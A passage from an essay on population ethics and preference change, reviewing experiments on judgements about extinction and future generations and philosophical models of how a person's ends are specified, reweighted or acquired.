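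The argument from large numbers also does not undermine neutrality. Narveson's slogan is about making one more happy person, which people can judge without imagining a vast population. Broome's case against neutrality likewise involved only Cain. If Anna distrusts her feelings about vast populations, she has to work out what to think about them from cases that she can judge, and people disagree about whether w is zero in those cases. She should also distrust feelings on the other side, such as her awe when she reads about trillions of future lives, because it is no more a measure of those lives than the image of one oily bird was of 200,000 birds.

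### Picturing one future life

Anna can't picture a trillion people, so she might do what charities do and picture one. She imagines a girl in the year 3000 who is learning to swim in a cold lake while her brother laughs at her. The picture is detailed, and Anna finds that she cares about the girl.

Anna's picture of the lake would be the same whether a thousand people or a trillion were going to live after the year 3000. She can't find the number by looking more closely at the picture, but she can add it as a separate thought, and multiply by it if she accepts a theory that requires this.

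Anna also can't find out by picturing the girl whether it would be a loss if the girl never existed. Someone who accepts neutrality can enjoy the picture just as much. They can agree that the girl is happy, and that people now should not poison the lake if such a girl is going to exist. But they deny that an empty lake would be worse because the girl isn't there. When Anna tries to picture the empty lake, she is likely to start with the girl and then take her away, which is how people picture a death. Nobody in the debate about neutrality denies that a death can be a loss to the person who dies.

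She could check her reaction on a case from her own life. Her friends decided not to have a second child, and she could imagine that child with a name, a laugh and a fear of cold water. If she still doesn't think the world is worse without that child, then her feelings about the girl in the lake probably come from having imagined the girl as already existing.

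## Experiments with arguments and with vivid pictures of the future

Anna has already read Parfit, so nobody can find out what she would think today if she hadn't. Psychologists get around this problem by randomly choosing some people to receive an argument or a picture of the future, giving the others something else or nothing, and then asking everyone the same questions. If the groups answer differently, the argument or picture is the likely cause. The reason for the effect is harder to identify, because several of the five explanations of Anna's change can predict the same answer. Whether an experiment can distinguish between them depends a lot on exactly what people read and which questions they answered.

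### Comparing extinction with a smaller catastrophe

Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on 1,251 British people, using a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, the 80% catastrophe and extinction. Those who ranked them in that order then said which of the two differences was greater. In the control group, only 50 of 213 people (23%) said it was the difference between the 80% catastrophe and extinction. The researchers describe them as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

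In the notation used for Anna, the first difference is 0.8N and the second is 0.2N + wF. Extinction is therefore uniquely bad if wF exceeds 0.6N, which is 4.8 billion when eight billion people are alive. Anyone who expects a trillion future people and gives each half a percent of the weight of a living person should agree with the 23%. The others may give future people less weight, expect far fewer of them, or not have thought about them.

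To narrow this down, the researchers gave other groups different versions of the question. In one, they added a short reminder that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and go on to a long future, which extinction would rule out. In the "utopia" version, survival would lead to a very long future without war or crime, better than today in every way. Another version was about zebras instead of humans, and in another the catastrophe sterilized people without killing anyone. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students.

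| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Long-term prompt | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | not tested |

*Share of those giving the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.*

The long-term prompt raised the British share by 27 percentage points. A few sentences are unlikely to have given that many people a new final value. More likely, they already cared somewhat about humanity's future but hadn't applied that concern to the question. Some may also have assumed that the survivors of a catastrophe that killed 80% of people would never recover, in which case the prompt corrected a factual belief. Because the prompt both supplied a fact and drew attention to it, the experiment can't separate the effect of learning that fact from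 the effect of reasoning from what people already believed and valued. It also can't show that any particular person changed their mind, since each participant saw only one version.

Half of the British participants who read the prompt still thought the first difference was greater. Some may be neutral about future lives, and others may expect those lives to be mediocre. In an earlier survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people expected the future to be about as good as the present, and that those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse.

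The jump from 50% to 77% in the utopia version has several possible explanations. It could be evidence against neutrality, because if adding happy people doesn't make the world better, it shouldn't matter that they would be even happier. But utopian lives may be good enough to fall above the neutral range. The utopia version also mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, which would matter to people who care mostly about the sciences and the arts, whatever they think about adding happy lives. And it said that survival would lead to a long and happy future, so participants didn't have to weigh the chance that the survivors would ruin it.

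The infertility version comes closest to isolating w, because nobody dies in it. The researchers had suspected that people in the control group were thinking mainly about the victims, and the British results for zebras and infertility fit this suspicion. But in the US sample, the infertility result did not clearly differ from the control. In both countries, more than half of respondents still thought the first 80% mattered more. They may have treated infertility as a harm to those who suffer it, and most of that harm comes with the first 80%.

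The researchers also gave their questions to 71 people who devote themselves to reducing the risk of extinction, and this group consistently judged extinction to be uniquely bad. This doesn't show that working on the subject changes people's judgement, because those who already thought extinction uniquely bad had more reason to take up the work.

### Whether most people are neutral about new lives

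If Broome is right that neutrality is our most common intuition about population, most readers of Parfit begin with w at or near zero. The evidence is mixed. Schubert and colleagues asked the 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not better) to 7 (definitely better). This is slightly above the midpoint, but it could reflect either many neutral people or two groups who disagree. Believing that a happy person improves the world correlated weakly with thinking extinction bad (r = 0.22).

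In *Population Ethical Intuitions* (2022), Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked more detailed questions in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On average, participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. This contradicts neutrality, at least as a description of what most people say when asked directly. Some people who think that population ethics gave them a positive w may already have had one but never had a reason to express it.

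Participants cared about both the total and the average wellbeing of a population. Because they cared about the average, they preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered less than everyone else. Scott Alexander's example of the five billion people in hell is meant to show that nobody should accept this preference. Prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for the better total.

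That is about as close as these experiments come to testing reflection on population ethics itself. Someone who stops wanting to add people to a suffering population has probably noticed a conflict with her existing view that suffering is bad, and can correct the mistake without adopting a new value. The result is harder to interpret when everyone in both populations is happy. Participants asked to think carefully may assume they should calculate total happiness, which favours the total view, even if they don't care whether the extra people exist. Reflecting for a few minutes in a survey is also very different from working through the replies of Rabinowicz or Frick, which might have moved some participants back towards neutrality.

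### A changed judgement with unchanged priorities

People can also change their view of how serious extinction is without wanting anything different done about it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China how likely extinction is this century, and how likely it would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answers were 5% and 30% in the American sample, and 15% and 40% in the Chinese sample. About two thirds of each sample called extinction within the next hundred years a bad outcome, and most of the others called it neither good nor bad.

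The researchers then tested whether they could lower the chance of human extinction that people required before making its prevention the top priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people. This was meant to make them notice how much more is at stake when everyone on Earth might die. It lowered the median required chance of human extinction from 20% to 9.5%.

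All participants then said how they would divide limited resources between extinction risks and five other issues, such as healthcare and education. The scale ran from −3, strongly favouring the other issue, to +3, strongly favouring extinction risks. The average was 0.54 for people who hadn't answered the question about the city and 0.64 for those who had, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In another experiment, with 568 people, a 10- to 15-minute course in multiplying the likelihood of a disaster by its size didn't change priorities either.

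If people derived their priorities from their views about likelihood and stakes, a lower threshold should have changed the priorities of at least some of them. Coleman and colleagues conclude that people mostly don't form their priorities this way. But the city question may simply have given people a number to go below. Someone who has just answered 10% for a city will feel some pressure to give a smaller figure for the whole world, even if her view of extinction hasn't changed. In that case, there was no real change of judgement that could have affected her priorities. Either way, the experiment is a reason not to assume that people who accept one step of an argument will accept its practical conclusion.

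The answers also depended heavily on the form of the question. When the researchers asked about extinction on its own, 63% of an American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, just behind law and order. Yet in the experiment with the city, people slightly favored extinction risks over the other issues. These were different people, so the answers don't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but they are what we would expect if many people sincerely care about extinction and have never decided how much it counts against healthcare. If someone like that later decided to put extinction first, they would be specifying their values more than changing them.

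Participants who thought extinction would be bad also had reasons beyond the deaths themselves. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were that all human progress would be lost, that humanity would fail in its duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would suffer. An argument like Parfit's can therefore build on a concern for the future that most of its readers already have.

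### MacAskill's arguments in print and on video

European surveys suggest that concern for future generations is widespread. *Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers that 109,513 people in 34 countries gave between 2009 and 2011. In every country except Latvia (48%), a majority agreed that reforms should benefit future generations even if this requires some sacrifices now. But in other surveys with a yes-or-no measure, agreement ranged from 25% to 79%. Respondents could also have taken "future generations" to mean their grandchildren. Longtermists have to persuade people to extend this concern to much later generations.

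*Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) tested whether MacAskill's arguments increase concern for future generations. In the first of three studies, 1,033 Americans read four pages from the "Future People Count" section of *What We Owe the Future*, watched the first ten minutes of one of MacAskill's lectures, or filled in a personality questionnaire. All of them then rated seven statements about the importance of the long-term future, each for four time horizons between a thousand and a million years.

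The researchers report their results as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. When d is 0.2, a random person from the higher-scoring group outscores a random person from the other group about 56% of the time. The four pages raised longtermist belief by d = 0.21 and the lecture by d = 0.43. The lecture also raised support for laws to protect future people (d = 0.30), but the pages had no detectable effect on that support.

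The lecture increased support for protecting people who will live in 1,000 years or later, but had no clear effect on support for protecting people 100 years from now. This fits derivation fairly well. If people already want to protect the next few generations, and MacAskill persuades them that a person's date of birth doesn't matter, they should want to protect later generations too. The second study, with 969 Americans, had less clear-cut results. It used the same pages and lecture, but asked the readers to spend at least three minutes writing a reflection on the pages. Participants then learned that one of them, drawn at random, would receive $10, and decided how much of it to give to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that supports work to protect humanity's future.

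People who had read and written donated more than the control group (d = 0.21, p = 0.008), but their longtermist beliefs were not significantly stronger (d = 0.09, p = 0.24). If belief moves people to act, we would expect their beliefs to increase at least as clearly as their donations.

Writing about future people may have strengthened an existing concern for a few minutes, as Sinhababu's amplification would. But the donors may also have felt awkward about refusing money to a cause they had just written about. The expected cost was also small, since a one in 969 chance of giving up $10 costs about a cent on average. That makes it easy to be generous, and perhaps makes the result more sensitive to a passing mood.

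It is also possible that belief rose. With groups of this size, a result of 0.09 is compatible with a true effect from about −0.06 to 0.24. The upper end of that range is larger than the effect on donations, so the study doesn't show that the pages changed what people did without changing what they believed. Only the readers wrote a reflection, so the study also can't show whether the pages or the writing caused the difference between the groups.

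The personality questionnaire weakens these comparisons because people in the control group read no philosophy, wrote nothing and didn't think about anyone's needs. A moving essay about refugees or stray dogs might also have raised donations to a future-focused charity. Syropoulos and colleagues addressed this in their third study (844 participants) by showing the control group ten minutes of an Oxford philosophy lecture on another subject. MacAskill's lecture still raised longtermist belief, from an average of 66 to 71 out of 100 (d = 0.23), so his arguments evidently have an effect that philosophy lectures in general don't.

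In the third study, participants could earn money for the Long-Term Future Fund by searching up to fifteen pages of numbers for ones with an odd first digit and an even second digit. Both groups took on about 3.4 pages, so the lecture had no overall effect on how much tedious work people would do for the cause.

The researchers argue that the lecture indirectly increased the number of pages people did by strengthening their belief, since people with stronger beliefs did more pages. They estimate this indirect effect at a fifth of a page. But if the total effect was close to zero, either something else about the lecture reduced the work by about the same amount or the estimate is wrong. The estimate could easily be wrong, because the researchers didn't assign beliefs at random. People who care about strangers, or who want to please researchers, might score high on the belief scale and also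 do more pages.

The belief scale also mixes several things. A typical item asks whether positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Someone could agree more strongly because she cares more about future people, because she has learned how many there may be, or because she has become more hopeful that anyone can help them. She could even agree while her w stayed at zero. The studies therefore show that a short argument can change moral beliefs about the future, but not that it gives anyone a new final value.

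All three studies measured their results in the same session as the text or lecture. The researchers leave open whether the effects last.

### Letters from 2050

MacAskill's pages and lecture mostly give arguments. A few experiments have instead given people a detailed picture of future life. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) did this with American parents who had a child aged 15 or younger. Every parent was supposed to read about two versions of 2050, one in which the public supported strong climate policies and one in which it rejected them. One group got plain lists of facts, another got letters written by a language model in the voice of a stranger living in 2050, and the third got such letters in the voice of their own child, by name. In one example, the grown-up child describes getting married under trees planted by a reforestation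 project. In the darker version, the wedding moves indoors because the air is bad and the forest has burned.

Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, by 0.63 points when the letter came from a stranger and 0.54 when it came from their own child. Support for a package of climate policies barely changed, with estimated effects of −0.01 and −0.05 on a seven-point scale. The researchers also gave each parent a 50-cent bonus that could go to a tree-planting charity. The letters raised the share who donated by 3 or 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with an increase of up to about 9 or 10 points. Letters from the parent's own child were no more effective than letters from a stranger.

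This result is weaker evidence than it seems against the hope that vivid stories about the future will change what people do, because the letters didn't raise measured vividness. If people who read about the wedding pictured the future no more vividly than people who read a list, the experiment didn't test the effect of a more vivid picture. One of the measures also asked how realistic the letter seemed, and a person can find a dull report more realistic than a lively letter.

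In an analysis they hadn't planned, the researchers also found that parents who read the letters thought the good future less likely than parents who read the lists did, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. On Sinhababu's account, this pessimism could have weakened the force of their concern. Parents who thought the good future less likely probably also thought their own support less likely to help, though the two judgments are not quite the same. Some parents may have cared more after reading the letters but also thought that their support would do less good.

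Of the 2,422 parents who passed the basic checks, the researchers analysed only the 1,654 who had read both versions of the future. They had announced this rule in advance, so they didn't choose it to suit the results. But it left 659 parents in the group with lists and only 515 and 480 in the groups with letters, which suggests that the longer letters put more people off. The comparison is no longer strictly random, because parents patient enough to finish two letters may differ from parents who finished two lists. If patient parents are more inclined to support climate policy, this difference should have made the letters look more effective, so it wouldn't explain why they failed.

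The larger problem with using this study to understand Anna is its date, 2050. Most of these parents will know people who are alive then, and the children in the study had already been born. Parents don't need an argument to care about them. The letters could have strengthened an existing concern or informed people about climate policy, but they could not have tested what someone thinks about people who will exist only if humanity survives.

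### Speaking for later people and writing to them

Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues had more success when they gave one member of a group the task of representing the groups that would play later. In the laboratory game described in *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), small groups discussed whether to take a larger payment, which left less money for later groups, or a smaller one, which did not. Only 28% of participants chose the smaller payment in groups without a representative, compared with 60% in groups that had one.

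The effect is large, and real money was involved, but the game doesn't show that anyone came to value the future more. A representative may argue well for later groups without caring about them, as a lawyer may for a client, and the other members may give way because it is unpleasant to refuse someone face to face. The representative also makes the later groups hard to forget, which is what amplification requires, so the members may have been reminded of a concern they already had. The later groups were other players whose existence did not depend on the choice, so the game again leaves w out.

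Writing a letter to people in the future may be more effective than reading a letter from them. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a comparison of eleven short interventions on climate change, tested among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased support for climate policy the most, but only by 2.6%. None of the eleven interventions increased the number of trees that people earned through a tedious task, which was much like the number search in the study of MacAskill's lecture.

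Both that letter and the written reflection on MacAskill's pages had people describe their thoughts about the future in their own words. Deciding what to say to someone born later may lead a writer to connect the future with things she already cares about, or make a vague concern more definite. But she is also describing herself to an imagined reader, and few people would write that they don't intend to do anything. The parents in Powdthavee's experiment read their letters and didn't have to answer them. The experiments also differ in many other ways, and none gave the same material to two groups and asked only one to write, so we can't conclude from them that the writing matters.

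Even in the 63 countries, the letter changed what people said they supported but didn't get them to do more work. Something similar happened with MacAskill's lecture. Perhaps the effects are too weak to get people to make any real sacrifice. Or perhaps the people who sincerely changed their minds thought the task, searching through numbers, was a poor way to help.

### Combining a picture with an argument

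MacAskill's story of a hiker who leaves behind broken glass that could cut a barefoot child combines a vivid picture with an argument. In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues turned the story into an exercise for more than a thousand Americans. Participants imagined dropping a glass bottle on a forest path and hearing a child nearby, said whether they would pick up the pieces, and explained why, using details from the scene. They read that harm is harm whenever it occurs and that future people's lives have as much value as ours, then spent two or three minutes writing about what they could do for people born later. The control group did not do any part of the exercise.

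All participants then rated their moral concern for the present generation and each of the next fifty on a scale from 0 to 3. The exercise raised concern for future generations by d = 0.34. According to the researchers, concern reached about 250 years ahead in the control group and about 1,000 years ahead after the exercise. Concern for the present generation also rose, so participants did not feel they had to care less about living people to care more about future ones.

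The wider concern could come from derivation, since people who would pick up the glass for a child next week might see no reason to ignore a child in the year 3000. It could also come from amplification, because participants had just imagined a child about to get hurt. The writing might have helped too. The experiment can't separate these effects because each participant who did the exercise did all of it. Separating them would take at least four groups: one that pictures the scene, one that reads the principle, one that does both and one that does neither. The experiment is therefore evidence only that something in the exercise widens expressed concern. The researchers measured that concern by self-report and didn't check whether the change lasted.

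In two supplementary studies, the same researchers compared obligation with concern. Feelings of obligation extended about twice as far into the future as feelings of concern, but this could be partly or entirely because the two studies used different scales. Participants could give every generation the maximum score for obligation, whereas for concern they had to divide 100 points among the generations. Any remaining difference may reflect a gap between moral belief and desire, with people accepting duties to generations they don't care about.

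Another set of experiments is useful for thinking about reweighting because some of them used the same limit on points. *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025) tested the broken-glass exercise and a role-play in which participants imagined leading a government committee for future generations and wrote a speech. The first study, of 1,582 Americans, put no limit on concern. Both exercises raised concern for future people by about d = 0.25, and concern for family and friends didn't detectably fall.

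In the second study, 1,588 Americans divided 100 points of moral concern among family and friends, strangers and people in need, nature, and future generations. Family and friends got about 66 points in the control group, 63 after the broken glass exercise and 61 after the role-play. Future generations gained points, but strangers and people in need didn't lose any, and neither did nature. In a third study, the researchers tried the broken glass exercise on about 5,600 people in five countries. Future generations gained just one point over the control group's 10 or so, and family and friends lost about two.

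This is the best evidence in these experiments for reweighting, but it is weak. Participants could give one group more points only by giving another fewer, and in the study without that rule there was no clear loss. So a participant may have cared about her family as much as before but realised that, if she had to choose, she wanted to save a few more points for later people, which would be specification rather than reweighting. Family and friends also had the most points to lose, since they held two thirds of them. Future generations included everyone born within the next hundred years, so a participant could move her points to her own great-grandchildren.

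More participants probably dropped out of the role-play than out of the other two conditions. The researchers assigned participants to the three conditions at random, but the role-play group made up only 28% of the final sample in the first study and 26% in the second. Law and colleagues suggest that the speech was tiring. Those who finished it may have been more inclined than others to care about the future, which would exaggerate the role-play's effect.

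### What students bought after a class on meat

No experiment described so far followed people after they finished the survey. Better evidence of change outside a survey comes from research on a different subject, eating meat. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), by Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, reports a study of 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some students read an article about the ethics of eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, while the others did the same with an article about giving to charity. Students in both groups could also watch a short video on their topic.

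Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. Campus restaurant receipts were also available for 495 students. Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. The share fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. Unlike answering on a slider, buying lunch costs money, and nobody was watching the students for an effect when they bought it. The receipts are evidence that the change lasted outside the classroom, but they don't show how long it continued after the period they cover.

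A second study by the same researchers, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), comes close to the comparison that the broken glass exercise lacks. All 730 students read and discussed a philosophical argument for vegetarianism, and half also saw a film with factory farm footage. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% a few days later, and the film made no detectable difference to it. Meat purchases fell again, perhaps by more among those who had seen the film, but the researchers had receipts for only 113 students. If that pattern is real, it resembles what Sinhababu would predict, which is that the argument changes the belief and the footage adds force to it.

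The argument in the second study, by the philosopher James Rachels, relies on the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason. Nearly all the students would have accepted this before they enrolled, but most had probably never applied it to what they ate. The change in their purchases is therefore a good example of people deriving a new concern from an old one and acting on it. Anna's case is different if her w was zero, because a principle about causing pain doesn't imply that happy people ought to exist. Researchers studying that question would have to ask people about a couple's unborn second child before they read the argument and again a year later.

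## When an old value does not settle the new case

The students who bought less meat already accepted a principle that applied to buying meat. Anna may have had no principle that applied to people who might never exist, because every choice she had faced concerned people who existed or were going to exist anyway. If her wish for things to go well for people didn't settle whether a world is worse without these possible people, then deciding that it is worse neither keeps nor replaces a definite old value.

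### Deliberating about ends

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about what promotes their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't. *Deliberation is of Ends* (Kolnai 1962) takes the opposite view, and Aristotle's example gives it some support. If the doctor's patient can have either a longer life or a less painful one, she has to decide what would count as healing him, and she can't settle that by learning more about the drugs.

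David Wiggins read Aristotle's own remark as allowing for this. Something can promote an end by causing it, as a drug causes relief from pain, or by counting as all or part of what the person wanted. Someone who wants an interesting holiday must work out what would count as one before a train timetable is any use to her. Wiggins treats working this out as an intellectual problem that calls for practical wisdom.

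Sinhababu's theory of reasoning partly allows for this. His film-goer wants a good evening and believes that seeing the film would be one, and that belief is true or false. But a person with only a vague wish for a holiday may not yet want anything definite enough to make a belief about what would satisfy that wish true or false.

Henry Richardson built a general theory on the idea. In *Specifying ends*, a chapter of his book on practical reasoning, Richardson (1994) describes specification as a relation between two ends or two norms. He offers it as an alternative both to looking for means to an end and to deducing what to do from a rule. A deduction needs a rule that applies to every possible act, but according to Richardson, the ends people start from need not be universal in that way.

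Anna's wish that things go well for people is a good example. She could make it more definite in at least three ways:

1. Whoever lives should live well.
2. There should be more good lives.
3. Humanity should continue, and whoever lives should live well.

An empty Earth is no loss on the first version, because nobody there lives badly, but it is a loss on the other two. All three are still recognisably what Anna wanted before, since on each she still wants living children to be healthy. "Humanity should achieve great things, whatever this costs the people alive" would replace her old value, because humanity could achieve great things while life went badly for nearly everyone.

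### Whether the choice is arbitrary

If all three versions are faithful to Anna's old value, she can't have used that value to choose among them. An instrumentalist will say that she simply picked one and acquired a new preference, and that this shouldn't be called deliberation. Richardson takes this opponent seriously. He imagines an instrumentalist who admits that people can deliberate about ends, but still denies that deliberation can be rational when it modifies an end.

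The choice may also depend on what someone happens to read. The sociologist Herbert Blumer thought that collective taste in fashion begins as something "amorphous, inarticulate, and awaiting specific direction", until innovators offer models that give it a definite form. Stigler and Becker (1977) quote him in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* in order to disagree. Anna read Parfit, but if she had read Frick first, she might have settled on the first version and been just as sure that it was what she had always meant.

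Psychologists have a similar worry about individuals. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016) surveys research suggesting that people construct many preferences only when they need to make a decision, particularly when the problem is unfamiliar, and that how they do so depends on the context. Comparing a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody is a very unfamiliar problem.

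In his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), Richardson asks how a person can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily. Drawing on Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, he answers that she should specify it so that it fits best with all her other ends. A trained eye for the situation helps her notice which of those ends are relevant. He argues that the same method works for ends that people value solely for their own sake, and that Kantians as well as Aristotelians could use it.

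Suppose Anna thinks her friends' decision to stop at one child was no loss to the world. She also hates to see anything promising end early, and she wants later generations to inherit decent land. The first version of her value fits her views about her friends and the land, but doesn't let her extend her dislike of early endings to humanity. The second fits badly with her view of her friends' decision. The third fits all three views, so by Richardson's test she should choose it. She can also explain this choice to someone else, which she couldn't do if she had picked a version without a reason.

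I constructed this example so that one version clearly fits best. In other cases, two versions may fit equally well, or one may clash badly with a single end while the other clashes mildly with three, and the "best fit" test has no rule for adding these up. It also matters when Anna applies the test. If she has hated early endings only since she read Parfit, one of the ends she is using to specify her old value is part of the change that needs explaining. To find out what her old value could support, she would have to test for fit with the ends she had before she read him.

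I think coherence rules out many specifications of an old value but will often leave more than one. The choice among those is partly arbitrary. But a person who chooses among specifications that fit equally well isn't being unfaithful to her old value, because it wasn't definite enough to settle which one was right.

She can still truthfully say that something changed. In *Preference Change*, a 2023 introduction to the subject, Strohmaier and Messerli count gaining a preference where there was none as preference change. Their example is a person browsing a film service who at first has no complete ranking of the films and then forms one, which need not reverse any earlier preference.

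### Properties that motivate, and how they weigh

Specification is easier to compare with other kinds of change in a model that separates what moves a person from how much it counts. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from*, provide one. They start from the observation that nobody attends to every feature of the options in front of her. The properties that do motivate her at a given time make up her motivational state, M. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties against each other. If M(x) is the set of properties in M that option x has, then

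she weakly prefers x to y in state M if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y),

where ≥ means "ranks at least as high as" in the weighing relation.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with cakes that may be sweet (S), healthy (H), both or neither. Suppose someone's weighing of these combinations is {S, H} > {H} > {S} > ∅, where ∅ means neither. When both properties motivate her, she prefers a cake that is only healthy to one that is only sweet. When only sweetness motivates her, she prefers the sweet cake, because the healthy one has no property that motivates her. Her preference has reversed, although her weighing is the same.

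Dietrich and List prove that one weighing relation can cover all of a person's motivational states if her preferences satisfy two conditions. She must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. And when a new property begins to motivate her, her preference between two options that both lack it must not change. The proof assumes that whenever two motivational states are possible for her, so is the state containing just the properties they share. Dietrich and List leave it to psychologists to say why a property motivates someone, which could be because of attention, understanding, emotion or mere awareness.

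Now let Anna choose between two policies. Policy P saves existing lives, which is property L. Policy Q makes happy future lives possible, which is property F. (F was the number of future lives in Parfit's comparison, but here it is a property that a policy has or lacks.) Her weighing is fixed:

{F} > {L} > ∅.

Before she reads Parfit, only L motivates her. P has L, and Q has nothing that motivates her, so she compares {L} with ∅ and chooses P. The ranking of {F} above {L} makes no difference yet. After she reads Parfit, F also motivates her, so she compares {L} with {F} and chooses Q.

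A second Anna has been motivated by both properties since childhood. Her weighing used to be {L} > {F} > ∅, so she chose P. The book reversed the order of L and F, so she now chooses Q. A third Anna was also motivated by both, but her weighing didn't rank {L} against {F}. She chose P out of habit, then decided that F should come first.

| What happened | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
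| F began to motivate her | L motivates; {F} > {L}; chooses P | L and F motivate; {F} > {L}; chooses Q |
| Her weighing flipped | L and F motivate; {L} > {F}; chooses P | L and F motivate; {F} > {L}; chooses Q |
| She filled a gap | L and F motivate; no ranking; chooses P | L and F motivate; {F} > {L}; chooses Q |

An observer who sees only the two choices can't tell these women apart. The second has reweighted two final values she already had, and the third has specified one. The first may have gained a final value, if F never moved her before and now moves her for its own sake. But F might also motivate her only because she wants to do what is right, or because she has just noticed something she was always disposed to rank first, and her choices would be the same in each case.

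Theorists disagree about which kind of model to use even for ordinary preferences. In Dietrich and List's model, the properties that motivate a person can change, but how she weighs them stays fixed. Dietrich and List contrast this with a model by the logicians Dick de Jongh and Fenrong Liu, in which a person ranks properties by priority and her preferences change only when that ranking does. The first Anna fits Dietrich and List's model, and the second fits de Jongh and Liu's.

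Strohmaier and Messerli note that Dietrich and List's model doesn't cover specification. Dietrich and List say that nothing in their approach rules out incomplete preferences. I think both claims are right. The weighing relation can contain a gap, which will then show up in Anna's preferences. But specification closes such gaps, and this can't happen in the model because the weighing relation never changes.

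### Whether more choices would help

An observer with a longer record of Anna's choices could better tell the first Anna from the second. Suppose that before she read the book, someone had offered her Q or nothing. The first Anna would have been indifferent, because F didn't yet motivate her. The second would have chosen Q, because she ranked F below L but above nothing.

But the offer itself could change what motivates her. Dietrich and List count the set of available options as part of the context, and a change of context can make new properties motivating. When Q is the only option offered, she has little to consider except the future lives it would make possible. The first Anna might notice them for the first time and choose Q as well. To rule this out, the observer needs an independent reason to think that F was or wasn't already motivating her before the offer.

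Choices also don't show which property motivates a person. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a model on which she cares only about the colour of the cup predicts the same preference. He complains that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property a motivating one. In Anna's case, people she admires may also support policy Q. A model in which their support motivates her, and F doesn't, would predict the same choices until those people changed their minds.

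### Keeping tastes fixed

Stigler and Becker would try to explain all three Annas without any change of taste. Their treatment of music shows the method most clearly. Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the more they want to hear, which looks like a taste growing stronger. Stigler and Becker reply that people want musical *appreciation*, which they produce from listening time and acquired skill. If an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener four, the price of a unit, measured in time, has fallen from an hour to fifteen minutes. The experienced listener therefore consumes more appreciation, although her taste for it has not changed.

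One could treat Anna the same way, by supposing that she has always wanted to feel that she has done something worthwhile. Before she read about the far future, a donation to protect it gave her hardly any of that feeling. Reading gave her the skill to appreciate such a donation, so now it gives her a lot, and she has moved her money to where it buys the most of that feeling.

This fits everything Anna did, but it would have fitted equally well if she had read a book about malaria and moved her money in the other direction. Stigler and Becker complain that appealing to changing tastes gives people "endless degrees of freedom", but critics say the same of Stigler and Becker's own approach. Jacobs quotes Tyler Cowen, who sees little difference between claiming that listening changes the taste for music and claiming that it changes music's ability to relax the listener. Joel Sobel objects that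 the modeller can choose the amount of skill, what the skill does, and even what the person wants. Jacobs concludes that without further structure the approach is practically irrefutable.

For him, the stability of preferences is strictly speaking a matter of definition. When behaviour changes, an economist can say that the person's preferences changed, or can look for something else that changed and treat it as a factor in preferences that stay the same. If nothing turns up, the economist can assume that something unobservable changed. Frans Spinnewyn showed, for example, that Stigler and Becker's approach to addiction is exactly equivalent to a model in which rational people form habits, once one redefines prices and starting wealth.

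Stigler and Becker wanted economists to judge the assumption of fixed tastes by how much it explains, and never claimed to have proved it. They drew some surprising predictions from it, such as that time spent on music is more likely to grow with exposure when people's demand for music appreciation responds strongly to its price. A fixed-taste explanation of Anna's case would need to make a prediction of its own to deserve the same respect.

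A narrower version of the strategy, which explains changes only by new information, is easier to refute. Dietrich and List give several reasons to think that it can't explain every change. Someone who only learns must already have given some probability to everything she later comes to believe, so she must have been aware of it as a possibility. She also can't keep switching back and forth, because information accumulates. If for three years Anna prefers Q after every meeting with her friends and P by the following weekend, and hears nothing new at the meetings, learning alone doesn't explain her changes.

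Defenders of fixed preferences can still say that Anna's preferences are about options as she perceives them, and that only her perception varies. Dietrich and List show that their model can be described this way with the same mathematics, and they leave the choice between the two descriptions to psychology.

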